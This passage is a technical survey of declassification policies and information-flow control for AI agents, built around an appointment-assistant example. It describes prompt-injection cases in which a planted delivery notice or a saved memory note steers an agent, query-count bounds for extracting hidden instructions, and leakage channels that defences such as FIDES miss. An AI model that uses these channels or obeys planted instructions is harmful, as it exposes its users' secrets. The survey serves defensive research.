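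Delimited release and gradual release catch different mistakes. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe a program that copies a secret to a second variable, overwrites the original with 0, declassifies the 0, restores the secret and then copies it to a public variable. The program satisfies delimited release because the original variable is on the list, so its initial value may come out. It violates gradual release because the observer learns the whole secret at the final assignment, which isn't marked as a declassification. However, only delimited release limits what information comes out.

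The "who" question matters most for active observers. A property called robust declassification requires that an attacker who manipulates the system learn no more than one who only watches. The delivery notice whose small print makes the choice of slot depend on the door code would violate it. The "when" question arises if a seller wants to hand over information only after payment, or if the client wants the nurse to get the door code only after she confirms her visit. Askarov and Sabelfeld cover a related case by treating publishing a decryption key as a release of information. For example, a film distributor can send out an encrypted film early and publish the key on the release date.

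*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that controls what agents may do. Each approval to release text is valid once, for one acting agent, one destination, one exact text, and particular versions of the source data and the policy. The runtime doesn't establish noninterference, and it can't control what a recipient does with the text.

To limit what an observer learns at a release, Askarov and Sabelfeld suggest that the policy name an expression for each release, so that the observer may learn only what follows from its value. Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, give a general form of this idea. Let E(o₁ … oᵢ) be the set of secrets the observer has ruled out after i events, and let the policy specify a set Rᵢ of secrets that the observer may rule out at event i. The system is secure if

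E(o₁ … oᵢ) \ E(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁) ⊆ Rᵢ,

where the left side contains the secrets ruled out by event i and not before. For the answer "busy", Rᵢ contains only the empty slot. If the assistant added that the client couldn't drive afterwards, the colleague could also rule out physiotherapy and the blood test, which are not in Rᵢ. To recover gradual release, one lets Rᵢ contain every secret at a release and none at other events.

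After several messages, the observer may have ruled out everything in the union of the sets Rᵢ. The client can take this union in advance to catch combinations of permitted remarks, such as those about food and driving, that together identify the procedure.

*MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication; Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a scheduling example in which an agent knows why its user is unavailable, but a coordinator needs only one workable time. If the agent sends the user's full pattern of free and busy times, the pattern may reveal the reason even without words like "medical".

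The colleague could get such a pattern from our assistant by asking about every slot for two months. A physiotherapy patient might be busy for the same hour every Tuesday and Thursday. A blood test might take fifteen minutes one morning, while a gastroscopy under sedation might take a whole day. Every answer is a release and contains only "free" or "busy", so the assistant satisfies both gradual release and the client's policy, but the colleague can still work out the reason. The fault is in the policy, which permits the release of facts that together determine the secret, so checking whether the assistant complies with it would not reveal the problem.

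Xu and colleagues propose releasing less information. The application lists several possible disclosures, ranging from a full explanation to just a time, and their system sends the least risky one that still lets the recipient do its job. They tested this on 600 runs of coordination tasks with three small open models. When agents shared information freely, access to their internal messages, tool calls and memory raised the best attacker's accuracy in guessing the protected fact by 32.6 percentage points, and the agents completed 37% of tasks. With the system's basic version, the attacker gained 3.5 points, and the agents completed 57% of tasks.

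A single time can still reveal something. If the assistant always offers the earliest free slot, the colleague can infer from an offer of Wednesday at nine that all of Tuesday is full. A full day fits the gastroscopy better than the other two reasons.

### Permissions that change and observers who forget

A client may also withdraw a permission. Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, study systems in which users join and leave and data become more or less sensitive. They require that what an observer learns at any moment be allowed by the policy in force then.

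Suppose the colleague is standing in for the client on Monday and is allowed to know the medical reason, so the assistant tells them. The client withdraws the permission on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the assistant mentions the reason again. Whether this violates the condition depends on the colleague's memory. If they remember everything, they learn nothing new on Wednesday, so there is no violation. If they remember only the last twenty messages, the answer depends on whether Monday's message is among them. If they forget each message before the next one arrives, they learn the reason again on Wednesday, when the policy forbids it, so the condition is violated.

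A program can therefore be secure against an observer with perfect recall and insecure against a weaker one, as Askarov and Chong point out. The condition restricts learning, and an observer who forgets can learn a fact that one with perfect recall already knows, even though the forgetful observer never knows more than one who remembers the same messages.

Broberg and colleagues give examples in which repeating a disclosure seems harmless and others in which it doesn't. If an intelligence agency has permanently given the military a file, sending it again does no harm. But suppose a shop writes a card number to a log, clears the log and then loses permission to record the number. Writing it to the log again would be wrong, even though the log once contained it. Gradual release always allows repeats. The program `l := declassify(h); l := h` satisfies it because the observer learns nothing new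 from the second assignment.

Withdrawing a permission may also fail to protect information that was never released directly. In another of Broberg and colleagues' examples, a report contains the average of Bob's and Carla's salaries. Carla then withdraws her permission, and someone adds Bob's salary to the report, so any reader can now calculate Carla's. The definitions that Broberg and colleagues survey would all accept this, because they allow a disclosure as soon as some part of the policy permits it.

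An outside agent that keeps searchable logs has perfect recall of everything it logs, even if its language model can read only a little text at a time. Withdrawing a permission doesn't make it forget. If a nurse's agent has logged the door code, the client has to change it, and the new code is a separate secret that the agent has not received.

For repeated disclosures, however, it is less cautious to assume that the observer remembers everything. The agent's operator may delete old logs, or a new employee may take over a mailbox without the earlier mail. The assistant usually can't tell whether this has happened, so it should check each message both for a reader who has the whole correspondence and may combine clues, and for a reader who sees only that message. These checks would not cover every observer with a partial memory, but they would catch the repeated reason on Wednesday.

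An operator can enforce some forgetting within a single system. Xu and colleagues attach an expiry time and limits on forwarding, logging and storage to each disclosure, and a monitor enforces them. In their tests, 99.9% of attempts at forbidden reuse succeeded when the system controlled only the wording, compared with 0.4% when it used the monitor. The monitor has to control the recipient's access to its storage, which is feasible for agents run by the same operator but not for a stranger's mailbox.

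### Repairing a definition of release policies

Release policies can be hard to define correctly even in a simple setting. *Assuming You Know* (Chudnov and Naumann, 2018) presents a framework meant to cover many kinds of policy. The programmer writes assumptions into the code, each stating what an observer may learn at that point in the program. In one example, a survey program takes a private yes-or-no answer and two random bits. It publishes the true answer if the first bit is 1 and the second bit otherwise. The assumption allows the public to learn the true answer only if the first bit is 1.

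Let K be the set of input histories that the observer considers possible just before an event, given that another visible event is coming, and let K′ be the set after it. Let P be the set of histories that the policy does not allow the observer to rule out. The event is secure if

K′ ⊇ K ∩ P.

Chudnov and Naumann's main theorem is that a run is secure if it passes a step-by-step comparison with the runs on all other inputs. They call this property safety. The theorem is useful because a monitor or proof tool can work with the comparison directly, without computing anyone's knowledge.

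The published proof was wrong, as the authors acknowledged when they presented the paper, and the definition of P needed correction. The definition kept an alternative history in P if some program state satisfied the assumption, even if the program did not reach that state on that history.

Suppose the assistant is allowed to reveal whether Tuesday at ten is busy, and the slot is busy. The history with an empty slot should drop out of P, since the colleague is now allowed to rule it out. Taken literally, the 2018 definition keeps that history in P because a state with a busy slot exists, even though the assistant would never reach that state from an empty calendar. Answering "busy" then counts as insecure, although the assumption was meant to permit it. The same answer passes the safety comparison, so the theorem fails.

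*Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) instead requires an actual run. An alternative history stays in P only if running the program on it reaches the same assumptions in the same order as the real run, and each assumption holds when the two runs are compared at that point. This now excludes the history with the empty slot, because the slot differs between its run and the real one.

Naumann used the AI coding agent Claude Code to formalise the corrected theory in the Rocq proof assistant, which then checked the main theorem. The work took about three weeks at roughly an hour a day and exposed further mistakes. For example, the agent found a counterexample to a lemma stating that a visible event can never enlarge the knowledge set, so Naumann revised the definition of knowledge. The agent also proposed some poor repairs, such as adding assumptions that would have made the results less useful.

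The repaired framework still deals only with what is possible, so its policies don't limit how likely an observer is to guess a secret. Naumann's example is a policy that permits ten guesses at a password. This is reasonable for a long password, but ten guesses would have a one in ten chance of finding the client's two-digit door code.

### What an agent's memory reveals through its behaviour

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves a gradual-release statement about persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Its design aims to prevent attacks in which an agent saves text planted on a web page and obeys it weeks later. The model that plans and calls tools receives only opaque references to untrusted notes until a person or a checking model approves the exact text at a confirmation gate. A display transcript D records everything shown to the user, including at the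 gate, and every decision made there.

In their statement, the content of the untrusted notes takes the place of the secret, and the agent's behaviour takes the place of the observer's view. If one fixes the trusted starting state c, the user's typed input and the agent's random choices ω, the behaviour over n steps is a function

F(c, D, ω, n).

The notes can affect the behaviour only through the display transcript, D. If two possible contents of the notes produce the same D, they also produce the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour can't distinguish them. By Bayes' rule, the observer's posterior for the notes is the prior restricted to contents consistent with D. The observer therefore learns more about the notes only when something appears on the display. Jiang and colleagues derive this from a theorem they checked in the Lean proof assistant.

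The statement is about how untrusted notes influence the agent. It doesn't show that the agent keeps the client's medical reason from a colleague. Like the original condition, it sets no limit on how much a display reveals.

It also assumes that the observer knows ω, which restricts it further. Suppose an untrusted note contains a single bit, 0 or 1. The agent flips a coin, also 0 or 1, and the display shows only whether the bit and the coin are equal. The agent then opens its next mail with "Hello" if the coin was 1 and "Hi" if it was 0. An observer who knows the coin can work out the bit from the display, so the greeting adds nothing. If the observer doesn't know the coin, they learn nothing from the display, because both values of the bit remain equally likely. When the mail arrives, the greeting reveals the coin and therefore the bit, so this observer's knowledge grows at an ordinary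 message.

Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to observers who know the random choices. To extend the result to other observers, they suggest publishing those choices and counting them as released. Outsiders rarely know a hosted model's random choices, so without that step the proof doesn't cover the observers an operator is most likely to face.

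## A monitor that tracks what the observer believes

Gradual release allows any amount of learning at a marked release, and a limit of ten guesses protects a long password but not a two-digit code. A limit on the observer's probability of knowing the secret would address both problems. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) describes a monitor that enforces such a limit. A program holds a person's data and answers observers' questions about it. For each observer, the program keeps a probability distribution of what that observer believes about the secret and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. It refuses any question whose answer could push the probability of some secret above a threshold the person has chosen.

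Access control works poorly for this kind of data. A birthday greeting requires the day and month of birth, and a music recommendation requires the year. Many people wouldn't mind revealing either, but birth date, postcode and gender together identify 63% of Americans. Mardziel and colleagues therefore let a person set separate thresholds for single facts and for combinations.

### Four questions about a birthday

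In the main example, Bob was born on day 270 of 1980. He lets an advertiser assign a probability of at most 20% to the day, and at most 5% to the day and year together. The monitor's initial model of the advertiser's beliefs gives equal probability to each of the 365 days and to each year from 1956 to 1992.

The advertiser asks whether Bob's birthday falls between day 260 and day 266. A "yes" would leave seven days at about 14% each, and a "no" would leave 358 days at about 0.3% each. Both are below 20%, so the monitor gives the true answer, "no".

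A day later, the advertiser asks the same question about days 261 to 267. The earlier answer has already ruled out every day in this window except 267, so a "yes" would reveal the birthday. The monitor refuses, although the true answer is a harmless "no".

The advertiser then asks whether 2011 is a special year for Bob. The program returns "yes" if Bob turns 20, 30, 40 or 50 that year, and otherwise still returns "yes" one time in ten. A "yes" would raise the probability of each of the four matching birth years from 2.7% to 13.7%. The most likely combination of day and year would still have a probability of only about 0.04%, so the monitor answers. If Bob's birth year is not one of the four but the program returns "yes" by chance, the advertiser will think 1981 ten times as likely as 1980. This follows from Bayes' rule, even though Bob was not born in 1981.

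Finally, the advertiser asks about days 265 to 271. A "yes" would leave five days at exactly 20% each, which the policy allows, so the monitor answers "yes". It must then refuse every yes-or-no question that separates those five days, because either answer would leave at most four. A check made before any answers were known would have had to reject the combination of this question and the first, since two "yes" answers would leave only days 265 and 266.

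### Why refusals must not depend on the secret

A simpler monitor would work out the true answer, update the belief, and refuse only if the result passed the threshold. Asked about days 261 to 267, it would refuse to answer only for people born on day 267, so the refusal would reveal their birthday. The appointment assistant makes the same mistake if it declines to discuss the calendar only before a gastroscopy.

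Considering both possible answers doesn't fix this if the monitor checks only the probability of the true secret. Mardziel and colleagues show why with a 5% threshold on the birth year. The observer gives each year from 1971 to 1990 a probability of 3% and each year from 1951 to 1970 a probability of 2%, then asks whether the year is even. Either answer rules out half the years and doubles the probability of each remaining one, to 6% or 4%. Bob was born in 1965 in this version, so his year reaches only 4% and the monitor answers "no". But an observer who knows the rule can infer that Bob wasn't born after 1970, because the monitor would then have refused to answer. The ten odd years from 1951 to 1969 remain, each with a probability of 10%, twice the threshold.

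The safe rule considers every secret and every answer that the observer thinks possible. The monitor answers only if

P(s | o) ≤ t for every secret s and every possible answer o,

where t is the threshold. This calculation never uses the true secret. An observer could do it too and predict the refusal, so the refusal tells them nothing. The cost is that the monitor refuses some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

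Later work applied the idea to databases. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) supports policies such as "Mallory's belief that a patient has cancer must stay below 50%". Where possible, the method in *Synthesis of Probabilistic Privacy Enforcement* changes a query that breaks the policy into one that meets it, so the user gets an answer instead of a refusal.

### Approximating the belief

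Storing a probability for every possible secret soon becomes impractical. Mardziel and colleagues instead divide the possible secrets into a few regions, such as "days 0 to 259, years 1956 to 1992". For each region, they store lower and upper bounds on the number of possible secrets, the probability of each one and the total probability. To check a threshold, the monitor divides the highest probability any secret could have by the lowest possible total. This never underestimates what the observer knows, so the approximation can cause unnecessary refusals but not unsafe answers.

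A single question can turn two regions into eighteen, so the monitor merges regions to stay below a set number. With one region, it could no longer rule out that the observer would know the birthday after the first question, so it would have refused to answer. With two regions, it computed the exact figure in under three seconds. A program that enumerated the possibilities took about 17 seconds, and ran out of memory when the range of birth years grew to a century.

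Harder questions took much longer. One, used to decide whether to show a pizza advertisement based on education, age and home address, usually took between 150 and 390 seconds, but took 6,080 seconds at one setting. The monitor spent nearly all of this time counting the points in each region. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, found that simpler region shapes made the monitor much faster with little or no loss of precision.

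### From guessing chances to bits

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system leaks. One of its basic measures is the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before seeing anything, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so the chance is

V₀ = maxₛ P(s).

After a view v, the observer guesses the secret that is now likeliest. Averaged over all views, the chance is

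V₁ = Σᵥ P(v) maxₛ P(s | v).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V₁/V₀), where V₀ and V₁ are the chances of a correct guess before and after the view. One bit of leakage means that the view doubles the chance of a correct guess. Min-entropy is −log₂ of that chance, and *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) defines the leakage as the min-entropy before the view minus the min-entropy after it.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, can be high even when a secret is easy to guess. Suppose a password is "password" with probability ½ and otherwise one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely strings. Its entropy is about 51 bits, but an observer who guesses "password" is right half the time.

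For the question about days 260 to 266, V₀ is 1/365 and V₁ is 2/365, so the leakage is one bit. The question "Is it day 270?" also leaks one bit, although a "yes" reveals the birthday. This doesn't show in the average because a "yes" is so unlikely. Mardziel and colleagues therefore chose a stricter test, which applies their threshold to each possible answer, however improbable.

A monitor follows one actual conversation, which makes leakage harder to measure. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret that is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. An observer who learns that it isn't 00 knows that the first bit is 1, but their chance of guessing the secret seems to have fallen from 7/8 to 1/2, which would make the leakage negative. Soares and colleagues separate the belief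 that guides the guess from the probabilities used to score it. Under the updated probabilities, the old guess of 00 has no chance of being right and the new one has a chance of 1/2, so the observer has gained.

### How many replies an attacker needs

If each reply leaks a little, an operator would like to know how many replies are safe. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give the bound

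N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T).

Here N is the number of queries, T is what the attacker wants to find out, Z is what they see in response to one query, and ε is the probability of failure they will tolerate. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) I(Z;T) is the mutual information between Z and T, the average number of bits that one response reveals about T. The bound assumes that T stays fixed and that each response depends only on the query, T and fresh randomness. The attacker may adapt each query to earlier responses, in which case I(Z;T) is the value for the most revealing query. At 0.01 bits per response and ε = 1%, the formula gives 665 queries.

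As a general guarantee, this is wrong. If T is a fair coin toss and the response simply states the result, I(Z;T) is one bit and a single query is enough. The formula would require seven for ε = 1%. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for K equally likely secrets, which does hold:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T).

For a birthday and ε = 1%, the numerator is about 7.4 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least eight questions, and repeatedly halving the calendar takes nine. At 0.01 bits per reply, the attacker needs at least 743 questions. The simpler formula is still a useful rule of thumb for noisy leaks. For a secret with two values, it gives roughly the average number of queries needed by an attacker who adds up the evidence and stops once it is strong enough.

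Kaneko and Baldwin compared the formula with attacks on seven models from 2024 and 2025. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, elicit harmful answers or recover deleted training text. For attacks that adapted to the model's responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Attacks that paraphrased a fixed request did not show this inverse relationship.

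These experiments are weaker evidence about secrets than they look, because T represented whether the attack succeeded, not the hidden text. The estimates of I(Z;T) are also lower bounds, so an operator who relied on one could set the query limit too high.

### Sixteen prompts about the same prices

Each reply may pass a monitor's check and still add to what earlier conversations revealed. Lahjouji and Colaco call this composition, as opposed to inference from a single response. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured it in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) for small firms that ask a cloud model about confidential prices and costs. Software on the firm's side disguises the numbers before each prompt leaves, but the provider can link all the prompts from one account.

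Real costs are not public, so Li and colleagues generated synthetic firms with profit margins based on US tax statistics. Their attacker knew how the disguise worked and had typical prices and margins for each type of product. An estimate within five percentage points of the true margin counted as a recovery. One disguise replaced numbers with random ones in the same order. When the software drew a new random mapping for each prompt, the attacker recovered 25.0% of margins after one prompt and 59.4% after sixteen. Guessing from the typical figures alone would have recovered 20%.

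Disguising a number with new randomness each time gives an attacker another independent measurement of it, even though this looks safer than reusing the same randomness. Suppose the software multiplies a price by a secret factor between 0.1 and 10. One disguised price leaves a hundredfold range of possible true prices. If the software picks a new factor each time, sixteen disguised versions of the same price narrow that range to about 1.7-fold on average. The range stays hundredfold if the software reuses one factor, because the attacker sees the same disguised price all sixteen times.

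To compare the two policies fairly, Li and colleagues used a stronger attacker that considered all the products in a prompt together. Sixteen prompts raised its recovery rate by 30.0 points with new mappings and by 0.6 points with a reused one. Even with a reused mapping, the attacker can read the margin from the first prompt if one factor multiplies both price and cost, because the margin is then unchanged. New randomness is harmless if the disguised numbers depend only on the order of the true ones, because any number of prompts then reveals only that order.

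The appointment assistant also samples each reply independently. One reply about not eating lowered the probability the colleague assigned to physiotherapy to about 5%. A second such reply would lower it to 0.6%. If the assistant had stored its first reply and repeated it, the probability would have stayed at 5%. A monitor therefore has to carry its estimate of a colleague's belief from one conversation to the next.

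### What the monitor would need for an agent

The guarantee holds only if the monitor's prior matches the observer's. Suppose the client sets a threshold of 60% for each medical reason, and the monitor starts by assigning equal probability to all three. It lets the assistant say that the client can't eat, since this leaves the blood test and the gastroscopy at 50% each. But a colleague who already thought a gastroscopy 80% likely, and the others 10% each, is now 89% sure that it's a gastroscopy.

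Mardziel, Hicks and Srivatsa, in *Knowledge-based Security Policies*, give an example of a looser assumption, in which the observer thinks a person is between 30 and 60, with no age more than twice as likely as another. A monitor can check all the priors that fit such a description, but it will then refuse more often. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone proposed a leakage measure that allows for mistaken or outdated beliefs, but someone still has to supply the beliefs. An operator can get rates for a typical patient from health statistics today, but those statistics don't show what a particular colleague has heard.

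Differential privacy does not require a prior, but Mardziel and colleagues calculate that at a commonly recommended setting it would answer the birthday question correctly only 52% of the time.

The monitor also needs the probability of each reply under each secret. For the birthday questions, it can find these probabilities by analysing a short program with two possible outputs, but an assistant can write an unlimited number of different emails. An operator that runs the model can instead compute the probability of a drafted email under each secret in turn, as could an observer with a copy of the model. This is feasible today for three medical reasons or a hundred door codes, provided the operator also changes everything else in the context that depends on the secret, such as the length of the appointment.

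Blocking a draft based on this calculation would bring back the problem with refusals, because the draft depends on the true secret. The operator could instead sample replies under every possible secret before answering, and let the assistant reply freely only if all of them pass. Sampling would miss rare replies, so the result would only be an estimate. Limiting the assistant to a fixed menu of replies would make the check exact again.

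When nobody can list the secrets, researchers use a second model as a stand-in for the observer. In *InferPriv* (2026), a language model sees only the assistant's reply and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) trains a small classifier for a similar purpose. A correct guess demonstrates a leak, but when these models guess wrong, a better guesser might still succeed. A real observer may also be well prepared. The attacker in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) practises on the public model before choosing a victim, but must know the secret's length.

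Collusion is the hardest of the three to estimate. If Bob tells one advertiser his birthday and another his birth year, they can combine the two. Mardziel and colleagues consider keeping one shared belief for all observers, as if everyone pooled their answers. A shared belief makes the monitor refuse more questions, and it fails when answers are random. After Bob's random "yes" about the special year, the shared belief would make 1980 look unlikely. A second advertiser who never saw that misleading answer would still think 1980 as likely as any other year, so the monitor might wrongly let that advertiser ask a question.

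Mardziel and colleagues suggest banning random answers, but an assistant that samples its text can't do that. It could keep a separate belief for every group that might be colluding, but ten correspondents already form 1,023 groups. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) reported better results when the agents holding the data agreed on their answers together than when each tried to anticipate the attacker alone. That helps when several agents hold parts of a secret, but it doesn't help an assistant work out whether the courier and the colleague know each other or are one person with two email addresses.

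## FIDES and explicit secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for AI agents. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it, passes the label on to whatever is computed from the data, and checks labels before anything leaves the system. This is much easier than building a monitor that tracks an observer's beliefs, which is hard to do for an assistant that writes free text.

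### The planning loop and its labels

FIDES divides the agent loop between a planner and a planning loop, both ordinary code. The planner keeps the conversation history and chooses the next action, which can be to query the language model, call a tool, or finish with a reply to the user. The planning loop carries out that action. Tools read from and write to a shared datastore, which for the appointment assistant would hold the calendar, the medical notes and everyone's mail.

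Every message, tool argument and stored value has a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it, and an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". When the system combines data, only people who may read all of the inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If the client and the nurse may read the door code, and the client and the doctor may read the medical reason, only the client may read a note that contains both.

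FIDES gives a model's response the combined label of the whole context, including the tool descriptions, because any part of the context may have influenced the response. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. The guarantees depend on correct labels, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that propagates them among the system's trusted components.

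Before each tool call, the loop checks a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. Suppose the assistant has read the medical notes and a delivery notice with a planted instruction to mail the notes to a stranger. The first policy would stop the mail because the notice has made the context untrusted, and the second would stop it because the stranger is not a permitted reader of the notes.

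### Hidden results and typed answers

An agent that relies on labels alone soon becomes useless. Once the medical notes are in the context, only the client may read anything the model writes, so the assistant can't even confirm a lunch with the colleague. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, also notes that a context's label quickly becomes too restrictive.

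FIDES therefore hides some tool results from the model. If a field has a more restrictive label than the current context, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use this name as an argument in a tool call, and the planner substitutes the content, with its original label, just before the call runs. To send the nurse the door code, the model generates a call that sends her a message containing `#notes.code`. The model never sees the code, and the policy check passes because the nurse is allowed to read it.

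Sometimes the agent needs information stored in a variable. A second language model, which has no tools, can read the variable and answer a question about it, a dual-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The answer goes into a new variable and inherits the labels of everything the second model read. If the main model needs the answer to choose its next step, it can inspect the new variable, which adds the answer's labels to the context.

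The planner can require the answer to be yes or no, an item from a list, or free text. For the first two types, the software blocks any token that doesn't fit. The type becomes part of the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted text. A choice from k items carries at most log₂ k bits, while free text has no fixed limit.

These limits apply to each answer separately, and FIDES doesn't sum them across answers. Under its rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no". Seven such answers can give the door code in binary, but their combined label would still imply a single bit.

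A restricted answer can also be wrong, because a planted sentence may cause the second model to answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". *APPA* (2026), a later system, can restrict answers to a closed list too, but whoever configures it decides whether to trust a listed answer.

### The definition

Costa and colleagues state that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues introduced this property in *Explicit Secrecy* to describe what taint tracking achieves. Taint trackers follow labelled data through a program but ignore what its branches reveal.

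The definition separates a command c, which determines what happens next, from a state d, which holds data. For an agent, Costa and colleagues let c be the planner's state together with the latest message, and let d be the datastore. Each partial run yields a function g that describes what the same steps would do to any datastore. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two datastores agree on all public data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every datastore d₁, every partial run from d₁ with function g, and every d₂ =_L d₁,

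g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

In other words, one replays the steps that the agent took with one secret, using a different secret, and compares the public results. It doesn't matter whether the agent would have taken those steps with the second secret.

The appendix to the FIDES paper gives a version based on knowledge. The observer's explicit knowledge is the set

κ(c, d₀, g) = { d : d =_L d₀ and g(d) =_L g(d₀) }.

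The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run's function g and every datastore d₀,

κ(c, d₀, g) = κ(c, d₀, id),

where id is the function that changes nothing. This is the knowledge set of an observer who believes that the agent would have taken the same steps whatever the secret was.

Costa and colleagues call the two versions equivalent, but the second is slightly stricter because it lets d₀ differ from the run's starting datastore in its public data as well as its secret data. Suppose an agent calls a certain tool only if a public setting is 0, and the tool publishes the setting multiplied by the door code. The published number is always 0, so the first version holds. The second version also covers replaying the call with the setting at 1, which would publish the code.

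Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, although explicit secrecy is usually described as the weaker property. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs a secret h if h is 0, and otherwise outputs 0. The program satisfies noninterference because its output is always 0, but it violates explicit secrecy because one of its branches copies h to the output.

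### A secret in the model's context

Whether a flow is explicit depends on what belongs to the command and what belongs to the state. Suppose the assistant reads the medical notes and then writes to the colleague, "It's a gastroscopy."

1. The reading tool leaves the datastore unchanged, so g₁(d) = d. The notes enter the conversation history, which is part of the command.
2. The model query also leaves the datastore unchanged, so g₂(d) = d.
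3. The mail tool adds the text "It's a gastroscopy" to the colleague's mailbox. Its function g₃ adds this text whatever d contains.

If we replay these steps for a client who is due for physiotherapy, the colleague still receives "It's a gastroscopy", because the text is now a fixed part of the command. The public results are the same, so the explicit knowledge doesn't shrink. By the formal definition, there is no explicit flow, even though the assistant told the colleague the reason in plain words.

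Hidden variables don't change this, because the planner's memory is also part of the command. The definition covers only secrets that a tool itself moves within the datastore, such as a forwarding tool that looks up the notes and mails them.

The labels would prevent the mail because the model's response inherits the label of the notes, the colleague isn't a permitted reader, and the policy check fails. FIDES's mechanism is therefore stronger here than the property Costa and colleagues state for it. Schoepe and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the state should include everything that directly contains secrets. For an agent, this would mean moving the history and the variables into d and leaving only the choice of tool in c. The definition would then count the copied diagnosis as an explicit flow. If everything belonged to d, explicit secrecy would become a form of noninterference.

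### A taxi booking that reveals the reason

The labels don't stop every leak. Suppose the client asks the assistant to book a taxi home from the clinic. The taxi firm is allowed to read the address and the time, but only the client is allowed to read the medical reason.

1. The assistant reads the calendar, and FIDES hides the address, the time and the reason in three variables.
2. The second model reads the reason and answers whether the client will have sedation. Only the client may read this answer.
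3. The main model inspects the answer and finds "yes".
4. It books a taxi, using the variables for the address and the time.

The confidentiality policy checks the two arguments and allows the booking because the taxi firm may read both. If the answer had been "no", the assistant would have shown the client a bus timetable instead, so a dispatcher who knows how the assistant behaves can again infer a gastroscopy from the booking.

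Explicit secrecy still holds. If we replay the steps for a physiotherapy patient, the firm receives the same booking, so all three reasons remain in the explicit knowledge set. The dispatcher's actual knowledge set contains only one reason, because the assistant wouldn't have taken these steps for the other two.

FIDES has the information it would need to block the booking. It labels the call as well as the arguments, and this call's label restricts it to the client, because the model chose the call after reading the answer. An operator could write a policy that checks whether the label permits everyone who will notice the call.

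The integrity labels make it hard for an active observer to create such leaks deliberately. For example, the delivery notice contains an instruction to pick a time slot according to the door code. Either FIDES hides the notice from the main model, or the notice makes the context untrusted and the policy blocks the reply. The remaining implicit flows come mostly from the agent's usual behavior, which is what a passive observer learns from.

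### Would noninterference forbid too much?

Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive. In their view, enforcing it would essentially mean that once an agent has called a tool that may read secrets, it can't call any tool that may write public data.

Suppose the client asks the assistant to file the medical notes in a private folder and then tell the colleague that the client is away on Tuesday. The rule would forbid the message, even though the assistant takes the same steps and sends the same words whatever the notes contain. Noninterference therefore holds, at least if we ignore timing. The rule is a crude way to enforce noninterference, and hidden variables are a better one, because notes that the model never sees can't affect its plan.

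Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls solves it whatever the data contain. They classify 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-independent, along with a little over half of its banking and Slack tasks.

Now suppose the client wants a taxi only if there will be sedation. The paper's argument holds here, because the booking has to depend on the secret. The assistant could satisfy noninterference by always booking a taxi, but then physiotherapy patients would pay for rides they don't need.

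The client could still avoid falling back on explicit secrecy by declaring the booking a release, as in gradual release. Schoepe and colleagues show that explicit secrecy implies a version of gradual release in which every branch on a secret counts as a release. An agent with explicit secrecy can therefore disclose information through any number of these branches without anyone's approval, and Garby and colleagues object that relaxations of this kind are hard to audit.

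### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each task with every planted instruction for the same environment. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no injections succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded these after inspecting them by hand. In such cases, the policy had blocked the call, the action was permitted, or the attack had only changed some wording.

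The perfect score depends on correct labels. A field was labeled untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every field that contained an injection was untrusted. An operator wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks would use.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84 | 84 |
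| Basic, with checks | 42 | 44 |
| FIDES, no checks | 61 | 78 |
| FIDES, with checks | 50 | 61 |

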